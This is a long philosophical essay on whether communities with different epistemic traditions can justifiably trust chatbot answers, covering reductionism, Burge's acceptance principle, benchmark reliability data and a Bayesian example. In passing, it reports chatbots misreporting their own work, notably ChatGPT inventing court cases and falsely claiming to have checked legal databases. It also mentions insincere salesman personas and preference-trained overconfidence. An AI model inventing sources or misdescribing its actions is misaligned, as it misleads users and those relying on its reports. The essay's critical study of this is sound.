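# How communities with different epistemic traditions decide whether to trust AI testimony

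## What testimony is and why a chatbot's answer raises the question

In philosophy, testimony means telling someone that something is so, and by extension the belief a person gains by taking the teller's word for it. Philosophers developed their theories of testimony for human tellers. Chatbots, conversational products built on large language models, now give answers that look like testimony, and readers have to decide whether to believe them.

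Three people put questions to the same chatbot. A Muslim with asthma asks whether using an inhaler breaks the Ramadan fast. A hospital doctor asks for the dose of an antibiotic in a patient whose kidneys are failing. A maize farmer describes ragged holes in the leaves and asks what is eating the crop. Each gets a fluent, confident answer. The doctor can check hers against the hospital's dosing guide, and she knows that she will be the one signing the prescription, whatever the chatbot said. The farmer may remember that the last advice from a phone was wrong, or may want to hear first from a neighbour who has fought the same pest. The Muslim may accept that the answer matches what many scholars teach and still think that software, like a library, has no right to give a ruling.

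None of the three could manage by refusing everyone's word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* counts as testimony every occasion on which one person tells another something, not just statements made in court. Most of what anyone knows was learned that way. Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, pointed out that people depend on others to know even their own birthday and who their biological parents are, as well as for the belief that the earth is round. Science depends on testimony too, and the doctor relies on drug trials that other people ran. The philosopher John Hardwig, cited by Álvarez and Espinosa (2024) in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, held that a belief based on testimony is often better founded than one based on direct evidence. So the philosophical dispute, as Gelfert (2018) describes it in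 *Testimony*, is mostly about how and when people learn from what others tell them, and hardly at all about whether they do.

### Two accounts of the right to believe

Hearers usually expect a speaker to be competent, meaning in a position to get the matter right, and sincere, meaning that the speaker says what he or she believes. An honest mistake is a failure of competence, and a lie is a failure of sincerity. The two main theories of testimony disagree about whether a hearer needs evidence of competence and sincerity before believing a speaker.

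The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes reductionism as the view that a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if, and only if, the hearer has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable and has no undefeated defeater. The positive reasons cannot themselves rest ultimately on testimony. A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens the justification a belief would otherwise have. It can be a doubt the hearer actually has or, as the notes to the entry add, a doubt the hearer ought to have, given the evidence. The classic source for reductionism is *Of Miracles* (1748), in which the Scottish philosopher David Hume traced confidence in witnesses to "no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony". Hume held that observation had shown people to have fairly tenacious memories, an inclination to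 truth, some probity, and a sense of shame when others catch them in a falsehood.

Later reductionists disagree about how much evidence a listener needs. Global reductionists require evidence that testimony in general is reliable, which hardly anyone could collect without relying on more testimony. Local reductionists require only evidence that the particular speaker is reliable on the particular occasion. Critics object that even this would leave small children with no right to believe their parents, or travellers a stranger's directions.

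Anti-reductionism holds that a hearer may believe what is said unless there is reason to doubt it. Its classic source is Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, in his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764, included in *The Philosophy of Reid*). Reid thought that human nature contains two matching principles, a propensity to speak the truth and a disposition to believe what others say. He wrote that even the greatest liars tell the truth far more often than not: "where they lie once, they speak truth a hundred times". He supported the second principle by pointing to children. If trust in testimony came from reasoning and experience, it would be weakest in children and grow as they did, but it is strongest in children and experience reduces it.

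A common objection to trusting testimony by default is that it licenses gullibility. In Jennifer Lackey's test case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, reporting that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason either to doubt the report or to accept it. Lackey thinks believing it would be irrational, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a defender of the default can report the opposite intuition. The example was meant to be far-fetched, but people now routinely read good English from a source that is not human. They do have far more evidence about chatbots than the finder has about the aliens. The nature of the speaker matters even more in later refinements of the default, notably Tyler Burge's account of it as an entitlement and the assurance view, on which speakers give hearers a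 reason to believe by taking responsibility for the truth of what they say.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

Hume's evidence was about people, and so was Reid's default. A chatbot's answer has a different origin.

Developers start with an enormous body of web pages, books, articles and computer code. They split this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have a neural network predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. A network predicts the next word of a pharmacology textbook better if its numbers encode some pharmacology, so the model ends up with a good deal of factual information, along with errors and legends from the same text. To generate text, the finished model computes probabilities for the next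 token, and a program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

After the first round of training, the model can continue text but is not much use as an assistant. In a second round, it learns to imitate example answers written by people. People, or other models applying written guidelines, also compare alternative outputs and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the network towards the preferred kind. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the result, developers reward correct answers directly. Training on preferences instead rewards answers that looked right and helpful to the rater, so a paragraph about fasting or maize pests may owe its assured tone mostly to those preferences.

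Many current chatbots search the web, place the retrieved pages in the model's input and attach links to the answer. A user who opens a link can decide whether to believe its human author on the usual grounds, but a user who never opens it is still taking the chatbot's word that the page supports the sentence. Many products also display some reasoning before the answer, which is a less reliable guide than it looks. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that the mere presence of an apparent explanation can raise people's trust even when its content is random and unrelated to the output.

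### What is missing from the telling, or in dispute

Sincerity requires belief, and philosophers disagree over whether chatbots have beliefs. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says they have none, because language models lack any internal mechanism for forming, holding or revising them. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne are less sure. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) quotes their judgement that the models behind advanced chatbots probably have representations "at least somewhat belief-like", and in *Chatting with Bots* (2024) they place what chatbots produce in a middle category, "proto-assertion". *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) lists several authors who go further and hold that chatbots assert. It also raises the possibility that the theory does not depend on whether the inner state should be called a "belief".

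The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another of Lackey's examples, a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution from the textbook without believing it. Her pupils still seem to gain knowledge. If so, a speaker's lack of belief does not by itself stop a hearer from learning, and a chatbot might similarly pass on what other people knew. The comparison is imperfect because the teacher knows which book she is repeating and is accountable to a school.

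Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a machine could not be insincere. As Álvarez and Espinosa explain his argument, output that departed from the machine's inner state would be a breakdown, not a lie. This fits a speedometer better than a chatbot, because a shop can instruct a chatbot to play an enthusiastic salesman, and it will praise a product that the same model would criticise under other instructions, even though nothing has broken. Whether that counts as insincerity depends on the unsettled question about belief, but a hearer has reason to be wary of it either way.

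Chatbots also differ from human speakers in reputation. Álvarez and Espinosa observe that human speakers have a motive to be honest, because people who find a speaker untruthful withdraw other social goods as well. This is close to Hume's point about shame. A chatbot has no social standing to protect. The company behind it has a reputation to lose, which is a real incentive but a diffuse one, because that reputation depends on many millions of answers and nobody at the company has read the answer about the inhaler.

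A chatbot's answer also raises the question of who is responsible for an error. Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that asserting something is an action, and that because nobody can hold a machine responsible for its actions, nobody can hold it to account for the worth of its output. They worry that using a machine may also obscure which person was doing the telling. Courts can hold a company responsible instead. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But that chatbot was describing the airline's own fares, and it is much less obvious who has vouched for a general chatbot's answer about a crop or a fast.

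*Can Conversational AIs Testify?* (Faria, 2024) describes as orthodox the view that a chatbot is at most an instrument, like a thermometer. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, objects that the standard theory was built around human beings, and proposes "AI-testimony" as a separate category. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people's ordinary dealings with chatbot outputs work like an exchange of testimony, however the outputs are defined. All parties can use the phrase "AI testimony" if it means only a statement that an AI system produces and offers as true, whether or not it is testimony in the full sense.

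### Trust, reliance and two kinds of reason

Philosophers usually trace the distinction between reliance and trust to Annette Baier. Relying on a source means acting on its output, as one acts on a thermometer's reading, without treating the source as answerable for it. Trust involves dependence on someone's good will, or in Baier's words "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". The difference is clearest when something goes wrong. An early article on ChatGPT in The Conversation gives the example of a friend who has promised to water the tulips and carelessly lets them die, and an automatic sprinkler that fails to come on. The owner may feel betrayed by the friend but only disappointed by the sprinkler.

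Reliance can be well founded. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* gives the example of a washing machine that predicts when it will finish. The user compares the prediction with the clock over a few weeks and learns how much weight to give it, without asking whether the machine is sincere. The article in The Conversation concluded that people might sometimes rely on ChatGPT but should not trust it, because it was often inaccurate and could not take responsibility for what it said. The objection about accuracy concerned a product of the GPT-3 era and needs fresh evidence for each new model, but the objection about responsibility would stand even if every answer were right.

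Those two grounds reflect a division found in almost every community's dealings with AI. People can have track-record reasons for or against trusting a source, based on how often it has been right, and standing reasons, based on its qualifications, office, character or accountability. The farmer who remembers bad advice from a phone has a track-record reason, while the Muslim who thinks software is not permitted to issue rulings has a standing reason. The doctor has both, since she can look for tests of the chatbot's accuracy on doses and also knows that it holds no licence.

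Standing and track record are easily confused in practice, because people use standing as evidence of a track record they cannot inspect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares learning that a plant is poison oak from a local who knows a little about plants with learning it from a botanist with a doctorate who studies that species. The doctorate counts for more, presumably because botanists with doctorates are right more often about such things. In other cases, the speaker's office itself gives the statement its authority. A referee's decision counts because the referee made it, and a spectator with better eyesight cannot make one. C. A. J. Coady's influential definition of testimony groups standing and track record together, requiring that a speaker have "the relevant competence, authority, or credentials".

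One way to tell an objection to a chatbot's record from an objection to its standing is to ask what would change the person's mind. Someone who would accept the chatbot once it matched a human adviser's accuracy was objecting to its record, even if they talked about diplomas, while someone who would still refuse was objecting to its standing. One complication is that a record always concerns a particular kind of question. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise the limits of its reliability in a particular case, so it asks for responsiveness to the hearer's situation as well as competence. A farmer who doubts that general accuracy about maize carries over to one field in one dry year is still questioning the chatbot's record, but on a narrower kind of question.

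### Epistemic traditions

Reid allowed that experience limits people's readiness to believe what they are told. In *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity*, Diller (2010) inferred that two people can respond differently to the same statement, because people learn which factors override the default of believing. Much of that learning is communal. An epistemic tradition is a community's shared rules about whom to believe, on what subjects, and how to check a claim. The transmission of hadith, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, is a highly developed example. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a network of professional memorizers who passed these reports on for nearly a millennium, with the acceptance of each report depending on every link in its chain of tellers. Scientists have their own rules, and so do villagers who all know whose advice on seed has turned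 out well.

Religious, professional and local communities are useful to compare because they differ in how far results can settle an argument. No measurement shows whether a fast was valid in the eyes of God, so a religious community has to rely heavily on rules about who may speak and on what textual basis. Many have written these rules down, and some now have rulings on whether AI may issue fatwas, which are formal religious opinions. Professions can often check answers against outcomes or documents, but they also license and discipline their members, so they can show how accuracy and accountability conflict. Local communities may have no scripture or licensing board for the matter at hand. Their rules are mostly unwritten and depend on acquaintance and visible results, and the chatbot may have little information about their language or soil. One person can belong to all three kinds of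 community. The doctor may be a Muslim from a farming village, and may apply a different rule to each of the three questions.

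## The case for trusting a chatbot only on evidence of its reliability

Reductionists would advise the doctor, the farmer and the Muslim to find out how often the chatbot is right about the kind of question they are asking before they believe it. But this is hard for an ordinary user to find out. Philosophers faced the same difficulty with human speakers, and their attempts to get around it show which parts of the problem are new with chatbots.

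### Evidence about speakers in general, and about this one

A global reductionist who hears that a friend has a new puppy concludes that the friend probably does, because people mostly say true things. C. A. J. Coady objected in *Testimony* (1992) that nobody can establish this general premise alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a hearer might check Alice's statements against Bill's and Bill's against Carly's, but must then either return to Alice or find a fourth person, and so on without end. Checking in person helps little, since hardly anyone can confirm much medicine or history first-hand. The *Review of Coady, C.A. J. Testimony* traces the difficulty to Hume's use of "we". Humanity has collectively observed many truthful witnesses, but each person knows about nearly all of those observations from other people's reports.

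*David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony* defends Hume, reading him as holding that trust in witnesses rests on what people learn about human nature from observation. *Is Hume really a reductivist?* (2002) disputes that he had a theory of testimony at all. If the first reading is right, Hume's evidence is not much help with chatbots, because we can't learn anything about a neural network from the fact that people feel shame when caught lying.

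In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker (1994) agreed with Coady that the global project is hopeless but denied that anyone needs it. She defended local reductionism, the more limited claim that a hearer can sometimes have independent evidence that a speaker is trustworthy, meaning sincere and competent, about a particular statement. She thought a hearer should stay alert to signs of dishonesty and may presume sincerity if there are none. A hearer may also presume competence, but only on matters that people nearly always get right, such as their own names, what they had for breakfast or a familiar object in front of them. On anything harder, the hearer needs to know something about the speaker's abilities.

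Some psychologists doubt that people are any good at spotting false statements, which would make this monitoring a weak filter even between humans. A chatbot has no face or tone of voice to monitor, and the list of safe subjects is wrong for it too. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) compared where people and models go wrong on *Humanity's First Exam*, a test that Google researchers built from questions most people find easy. People did best on questions about pictures and worst on mathematical and rule-following ones, and the order was reversed for the models. Someone who assumes that a system can count the coffee mugs in a photograph because it can do advanced mathematics is applying a rule learned from people.

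That leaves the chatbot's track record, which Fricker considered second best even for human speakers. She thought that a prediction based on understanding a speaker's psychology should override an extrapolation from past successes, and users have no comparable understanding of a chatbot. She also described a "barometer" approach, in which an observer looks for correlations between the sounds creatures make and the state of the world without treating the creatures as agents. She set this approach aside because she did not consider it testimony. Anyone who relies on a chatbot purely because of its test scores takes roughly this approach.

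### Evidence that itself arrives by testimony

Grindrod (2019), in *Computational Beliefs*, argued that reductionism is correct for beliefs formed from the output of machine-learning algorithms, whether or not it is correct for human testimony. He imagined an unknown app appearing on someone's phone and displaying a message that a person in California had read the owner's paper and was not impressed. The owner seems to have no right to believe this by default. Grindrod also thought that Coady's objection does not apply to apps, because they behave more stably than people and have no intention to mislead. A driver can therefore compare Google Maps with the actual traffic until it is clear how reliable the app is.

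A chatbot's reliability is harder to check than that of Google Maps, which answers one kind of question and whose mistakes a driver soon notices. People ask chatbots about all sorts of things, often cannot find out whether the answer was right, and may get a different answer to the same question tomorrow. Most of them therefore depend on tests that other people have run. Grindrod allows that a company's accuracy claim or a trusted friend's recommendation can count as a reason to trust an app. Strict reductionism excludes such reasons because they rest on testimony themselves. But using them does not lead to Coady's circle, which arises when testimony in general is used to justify trusting testimony in general. Someone who already accepts a good deal of human testimony can use people's reports about chatbots to decide whether to trust chatbots too, without assuming the answer.

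The human reports vary in quality. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, but OpenAI also sells the model. Soon after the launch, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the company had raised some of the published figures and was still changing others. A user relying on the launch figures might have been using numbers that the company had already replaced.

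Independent testers have less of a stake in the result, but chatbots now take part in the testing, which brings back some of the circularity. For Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall, a language model generated the 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. For a separate test, Kelly and colleagues had people write the questions and reference answers, and had four other people attempt each original question. They used one of Google's models to grade the answers, then had a model from Anthropic re-examine those marked wrong, and it judged about 3% of them possibly correct. This still relies on one chatbot to assess another, though against reference answers written by people.

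### Judging an unknown source

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) takes the position of a user reading a chatbot's claim and considers five methods that readers already use to judge claims by strangers online: the source's authority, the plausibility of its style, the plausibility of its content, calibration and sampling. His examples come from 2023, mostly from ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. He concludes that none of the five works reliably for chatbots, but he does not claim to have proved that nobody could ever have good reason to trust one.

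Authority belongs to established sources, and Magnus thinks a chatbot is not the kind of thing that can have it. He calls its output bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of the lawyers asked if the decisions were genuine, ChatGPT's reply was that it had looked them up in legal databases, which it could not access. Magnus says proper citation is a job for an ordinary database search. Chatbots with search tools now run such searches, so a reader who opens the link can rely on the page's authority instead of the chatbot's.

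A person's writing style is useful evidence of what they know, because someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics. A language model learns the style whether or not the content is right. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, add that users find it hard to match their trust to a system's trustworthiness when it converses fluently and its workings are hidden. One of them asked ChatGPT in March 2023 when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa, and it answered 1802. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but their wrong answers are still as well written as their correct ones.

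Implausible content remains a good reason to reject an answer. When Magnus asked about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", ChatGPT credited it to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, although the name itself shows that this is wrong. He thinks plausible content is no reason to accept an answer, because people usually signal when they are guessing, whereas a chatbot's expressions of confidence are set independently of the claim. Kelly and colleagues found that when models answered incorrectly, Anthropic's expressed doubt or offered alternatives 39% of the time, Google's 14% and OpenAI's 7%. Most of the wrong answers therefore came without a hedge, but the researchers did not check how often correct answers were hedged, so it is unclear whether a hedge is a useful warning.

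Calibration means testing a source on what one already knows and, if it does well, trusting it on what one does not. It works with people because it would be a coincidence if the speaker's knowledge ran out exactly where the listener's did. Magnus found that ChatGPT could explain a well-known argument about inductive risk well and then be flatly wrong about a closely related thesis. The Google test supports his finding. It uses sets of four questions that differ only in details such as names, order or layout, and failing one question only weakly predicted failing the other three. In 61% to 85% of the sets where one of the twelve best models failed at all, the model had trouble with exactly one question and solved the other three on all six attempts. Calibration works better for broad subjects. GPT-6.2 Astra's estimated chance of solving a whole set on every try was 98% in mathematics and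 rule-following but 89% in reasoning and language, and Artificial Analysis likewise advises choosing a model by its performance on the intended use. A doctor could therefore perhaps learn that a chatbot is good on antibiotics, but not that it is right about a particular patient.

The last method, sampling, is to consult several sources and believe what they agree on. Magnus thought that asking one chatbot several times, or several chatbots once, leaves the user little better off. Repetition does expose intermittent errors, which made up about half of the shortfall in consistency that Kelly and colleagues measured. The other half came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, where repetition gives false reassurance. For the most consistent model, GPT-6.2 Astra, asking again is almost useless, because at least one of four attempts was right on 97.9% of questions and all four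 were right on 97.5%. Models from different companies are not fully independent either. In one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while models had little trouble with the other three. The researchers counted failures, not whether the wrong answers matched, so a second chatbot may still disagree with the first and alert the user. But agreement between two chatbots is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers.

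### Whether a chatbot has a model of the world

Magnus's case against authority and style also depends on the claim that a chatbot has a model of discourse but no model of the world. He imagines a language model trained on chess games and everything people say about chess. When asked to play, it will sometimes make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer instead. He discusses Othello-GPT as an apparent counterexample. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained this small model on transcripts of Othello games and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that its training data contained only games, and that in a chatbot any such representation would be "merely a virtual model inside its model of all of discourse".

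The restriction to game transcripts does not matter much. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark read the approximate latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of events, from the internal activity of the Llama 2 models, which learned from general text. There is also evidence from behaviour. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of game-like environments designed to be new to the player, who has to discover their rules by acting. According to OpenAI, it beat the company's baseline for human efficiency on 96% of the levels. It is hard to see how statistics about discourse alone could produce these results, or machine-checked proofs of long-open mathematical problems.

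Magnus is still right that the surrounding discourse sometimes determines the answer. In 8% of the wrong answers in the Google test, the model either accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a famous riddle after the researchers had changed a key condition. Saying that a chatbot has "no model of the world" is therefore too strong, but a reader often cannot tell whether an answer reflects the situation described or the usual wording of similar questions. Even a perfect model of the world would not be enough to justify trust, because a skilled liar also has a very good one.

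### Why one figure misleads

Reliability is often defined as the proportion of a source's statements that are true. Magnus thinks a single figure for this makes no sense for chatbots, because it would change with the product, the version, the topic and the phrasing. Current tests show how much such a figure would leave out. Kelly and colleagues report how often a model is right on a single try, and they estimate its chances of being right on all four tries at the same question and on all sixteen tries at a set of four questions (four tries each). The table gives their results for four of the models.

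| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all four tries at one question | Right on all sixteen tries at a set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1% | 91.5% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 scores 6.6 percentage points below GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points below it over sixteen tries. This is partly because the test counts a refusal as a failure, although a refusal does not mislead anyone.

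These error rates don't reflect everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already failed and allowed no search or other tools. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers. A person working alone correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final test, so the best models do better than an individual human on one attempt.

Accuracy also leaves out how a model handles questions it cannot answer correctly. Artificial Analysis therefore measures how often a model answers such questions wrongly instead of declining to answer. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. If the first guesses wrongly on 60% of the remaining 40, it gives 24 wrong answers, and a user can expect about 71% of its answers to be right. If the second guesses wrongly on 5% of them, it gives two wrong answers, and about 97% of its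 answers are right. Accuracy alone would rate the two as equal. The guessing rate alone would be a poor guide too, because a model can achieve a low rate while answering few questions. In a slightly older ranking by Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably answers few questions correctly and declines nearly all the rest. The most accurate model in that ranking, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly.

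Test results also go out of date. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, the estimated chance of getting all sixteen tries right was 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.7% for its successor, Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone who judged the newer model by the older one's score would have trusted it too little.

### Two communities and one source

People with the same evidence can come to trust a source to different degrees. Suppose one community gives a claim a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.05. They ask a new source, about which neither knows anything, whether the claim is true, and it answers yes. Before it answered, both communities thought it equally likely that the source was reliable, meaning right 90% of the time, or no better than a coin toss.

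Each community now has to work out how likely that answer was under each hypothesis about the source. A reliable source answers yes when the claim is true and it gets it right, or when the claim is false and it gets it wrong. A source that answers by coin toss gives a yes half the time, whether or not the claim is true. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the new confidence that the source is reliable equals the probability that it is reliable and answers yes, divided by the total probability that it answers yes.

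| Step | First community | Second community |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the claim beforehand | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Chance that a reliable source says yes | 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86 | 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14 |
| Chance that a coin toss says yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Confidence that the source is reliable, afterwards | (0.5 × 0.86) ÷ (0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.50) = 0.63 | (0.5 × 0.14) ÷ (0.5 × 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.50) = 0.22 |

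Both communities started at 0.50 and followed the same rule. The answer was surprising given what the second community already believed, and a coin toss produces surprising answers more often than a reliable source does, so the community is not being stubborn. People reason the same way when they doubt a thermometer that reads 30°C while it is snowing.

Both communities become more confident in the claim, the first going from 0.95 to about 0.98 and the second from 0.05 to about 0.11, so even the sceptics give the source some weight. Fricker warned that a hearer should weigh an incredible statement using their earlier opinion of the speaker, not one the statement has already lowered. The calculation is consistent with this. The second community reaches 0.11 by using its original rating of 0.50 for the source, and using the lowered rating of 0.22 would count the claim's improbability twice.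 It should, however, use 0.22 for the source's next statement.

The disagreement therefore spreads to other subjects. If the source next answers a question on which both communities are evenly divided, the first will assign a probability of about 0.75 to its answer being correct and the second about 0.59, although they never disagreed about that subject. If the source instead makes two more statements on separate matters, to which the communities again assign probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the first community's confidence that it is reliable rises to 0.84 and the second's falls to 0.02.

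The example is a simple version of models that philosophers have studied for some time. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), also modelled a witness who may be either reliable or in effect answering at random. *How Good Is Your Evidence and How Would You Know?* (2018), by Ulrike Hahn, Christoph Merdes and Momme von Sydow, uses simulations to compare ways of estimating a source's quality. These include judging it by outcomes and judging it by whether its statements fit what one already believes, as the two communities do. If a community that judges by fit has mistaken beliefs, it will lose trust in the sources that could correct them. Judging by fit is not simply an error, though, since a person who never trusted a source less for saying absurd things would be gullible. *Formal Models of Source Reliability* (2021), a later comparison of the main models by the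 same three researchers, concludes that important questions about how people ought to revise their trust remain unresolved.

An independent check can remove most of the disagreement about the source. Suppose that after the first disputed answer, both communities ask the source ten questions whose answers they can verify themselves, and it gets nine right. A source that is right 90% of the time is about 40 times as likely as a coin toss to produce this result. The first community's confidence in the source rises from 0.63 to about 0.99, and the second's from 0.22 to about 0.92. They now nearly agree about the source, though they still disagree about the original claim.

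The arithmetic assumes that the source is about as reliable on the disputed question as on the ten others, and Magnus's experience with calibration gives reason to doubt that. It also requires both communities to accept the same answers to the ten questions. Farmers can check an answer by looking at the maize, and doctors can often consult a dosing guide. The nearest thing to a check on whether a fast was valid is a scholar's ruling, and the two communities may not recognise the same scholars.

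## Whether the default right to believe what one is told covers chatbots

Anti-reductionists hold that people may believe what others tell them unless there is reason for doubt. If this right covers chatbots, the Muslim with asthma need not test the chatbot on ten other questions before believing it. Whether it does depends on where the right comes from, and two well-developed explanations suggest different answers. Tyler Burge traces the right to the rationality evident in an intelligible message, and a machine might conceivably be rational. Defenders of the assurance view say it comes from the speaker's taking responsibility for the statement, which a machine apparently cannot do.

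### Burge's Acceptance Principle

The American philosopher Burge's Acceptance Principle, stated in "Content Preservation" (1993), holds that a person has a right to accept "something that is presented as true and that is intelligible to him", unless stronger reasons count against it. In a review of Burge's book *Cognition through Understanding*, Begby stresses that people simply believe what they understand others to be telling them, without using the principle as a premise. The principle is a philosopher's description of their right to do so.

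Burge calls a right of this kind an entitlement. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains, a believer with a justification has reasons for the belief, whereas a believer with an entitlement need not have any, or even understand what the entitlement consists in. A small child who sees a dog is entitled to believe that a dog is there, though she could say nothing about the reliability of eyesight. Eyesight does have to be reliable, however, at least in normal conditions. Burge therefore needs to explain why believing what people say is reliable too. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, sets out his explanation, which runs roughly as follows:

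1. An intelligible message is a sign of a rational source. Statements have to originate somewhere, and only a being that forms beliefs and intentions for reasons could originate them.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth. Such a being has perception, memory and reasoning, which give it mostly true beliefs and help it correct the false ones. Other things being equal, it also keeps to subjects it knows about and says what it believes.
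3. So an intelligible message is a sign of truth, and a hearer may accept it unless something counts against it.

Burge considered this argument a priori, meaning that it depends on the nature of reason and language, not on observations of how often people tell the truth. Hume's evidence was about human beings, but Burge's argument would cover any rational source, even a Martian or an intelligent blob, to use Graham's examples.

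Lying is an obvious problem for the second step, because it is often rational. Burge replied that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's personal interests. A liar may be acting sensibly all things considered, but one part of the liar's reason is then working against another. The hearer may presume that there is no such conflict unless there is some sign of a special motive.

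Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but has three doubts about this defence of it. First, a thing can have a function without performing it reliably. A rabbit's alarm system has the function of detecting danger even if most of its alarms are false, so reason could have the function of presenting truth even if it usually fails to. Second, testimony, like memory, gives back true beliefs only if true beliefs went in, and much of what people say depends on what they have perceived. Burge once held that perception is by its nature reliable in normal conditions, but he had given that up by 2003. The third doubt is about sincerity. Reason may well have the function of giving the truth to the person reasoning, whatever that person would like to be true, but it does not follow that it has the function of giving the truth to anyone else. Assertion is an action, and people choose actions for practical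 reasons. Someone who lies to prevent a serious harm has weighed two courses of action and picked one, with no obvious failure of reason.

These doubts make little practical difference for human speakers, since Graham agrees that people are mostly reliable and that hearers may believe them by default. For chatbots, it matters a great deal why that default holds. If it comes from the nature of reason, it extends to any rational machine, but if it comes from contingent facts about human social life, such as the shame of being caught in a lie, somebody has to show that something similar holds for machines. Graham's doubts about inputs and sincerity are also stronger for chatbots. Their training text contains errors, and training on people's preferences rewards answers that pleased a rater, so a model might represent the truth internally and still output something else.

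The first step is also less secure. Until recently, anyone who came across a new, sensible paragraph could be confident that a person had composed it. People wrote the text a chatbot learned from, but none of them wrote its answer about the inhaler, and it is disputed whether the model itself is a rational source. On Graham's reading of Burge, a hearer who unknowingly leaves the normal conditions for understanding language keeps the entitlement. Those conditions are the ones in which the ability evolved and in which the hearer learned to speak, and for today's adults all the speakers were human. Children who learn to talk partly with chatbots may be a harder case. A farmer may therefore believe a chatbot's text that a neighbour has passed off as his own, but this reasoning does not cover a farmer who opened the chatbot himself, because he knows what he is dealing with.

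### From the four-colour theorem to language models

Burge extended the default to some computers. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to 1,834 cases, which a computer spent more than a month checking. No one could read through the result. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded in 1979 that mathematics had become partly experimental, because belief in the theorem now depended on the premise that carefully written programs give true results, which is a claim about equipment.

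Burge disagreed in 1998, starting his argument from memory. A mathematician halfway through a long proof remembers having established an earlier step and carries on. She does not have to test her memory first, and the finished proof contains no premise about it. Burge called memory a resource for reason, and he thought that people may believe such resources unless something has gone wrong. Appel and Haken's program was another because it carried out their own reasoning, only faster. A thermometer is not a resource for reason, because trusting one involves more than reasoning.

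Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, accept this argument and use it to decide which AI outputs qualify. Their test is whether the process is "mathematically transparent". Appel and Haken could in principle have said at any moment which map their program was checking and how. Engineers understand the procedure for training a neural network, but in general nobody can say how the trained network gets from a question to an answer. Duede and Davey imagine a network that has learned to sort maps by whether four colours suffice and has no known mistakes. If it approved all 1,834 cases, mathematicians would have a strong inductive reason to believe the theorem, but not the warrant that Appel and Haken's program gave. Burge had said much the same of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow.

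Duede and Davey add that nobody gains mathematical knowledge from the genius's reports, however good the record. This seems too strong. Burge pointed out that most people first learned Pythagoras' theorem from someone else's word, and a pupil who has not seen the proof cannot follow the teacher's reasoning either. The relevant difference may be that other people can follow it, but then it matters whether somebody understands the reasoning, not whether the hearer does. Either way, the doctor and the farmer lose little, because inductive support is all that anyone has about antibiotics and caterpillars. They cannot treat a chatbot as an extension of their own reasoning if Duede and Davey are right, and have to go by its track record, as reductionists recommend.

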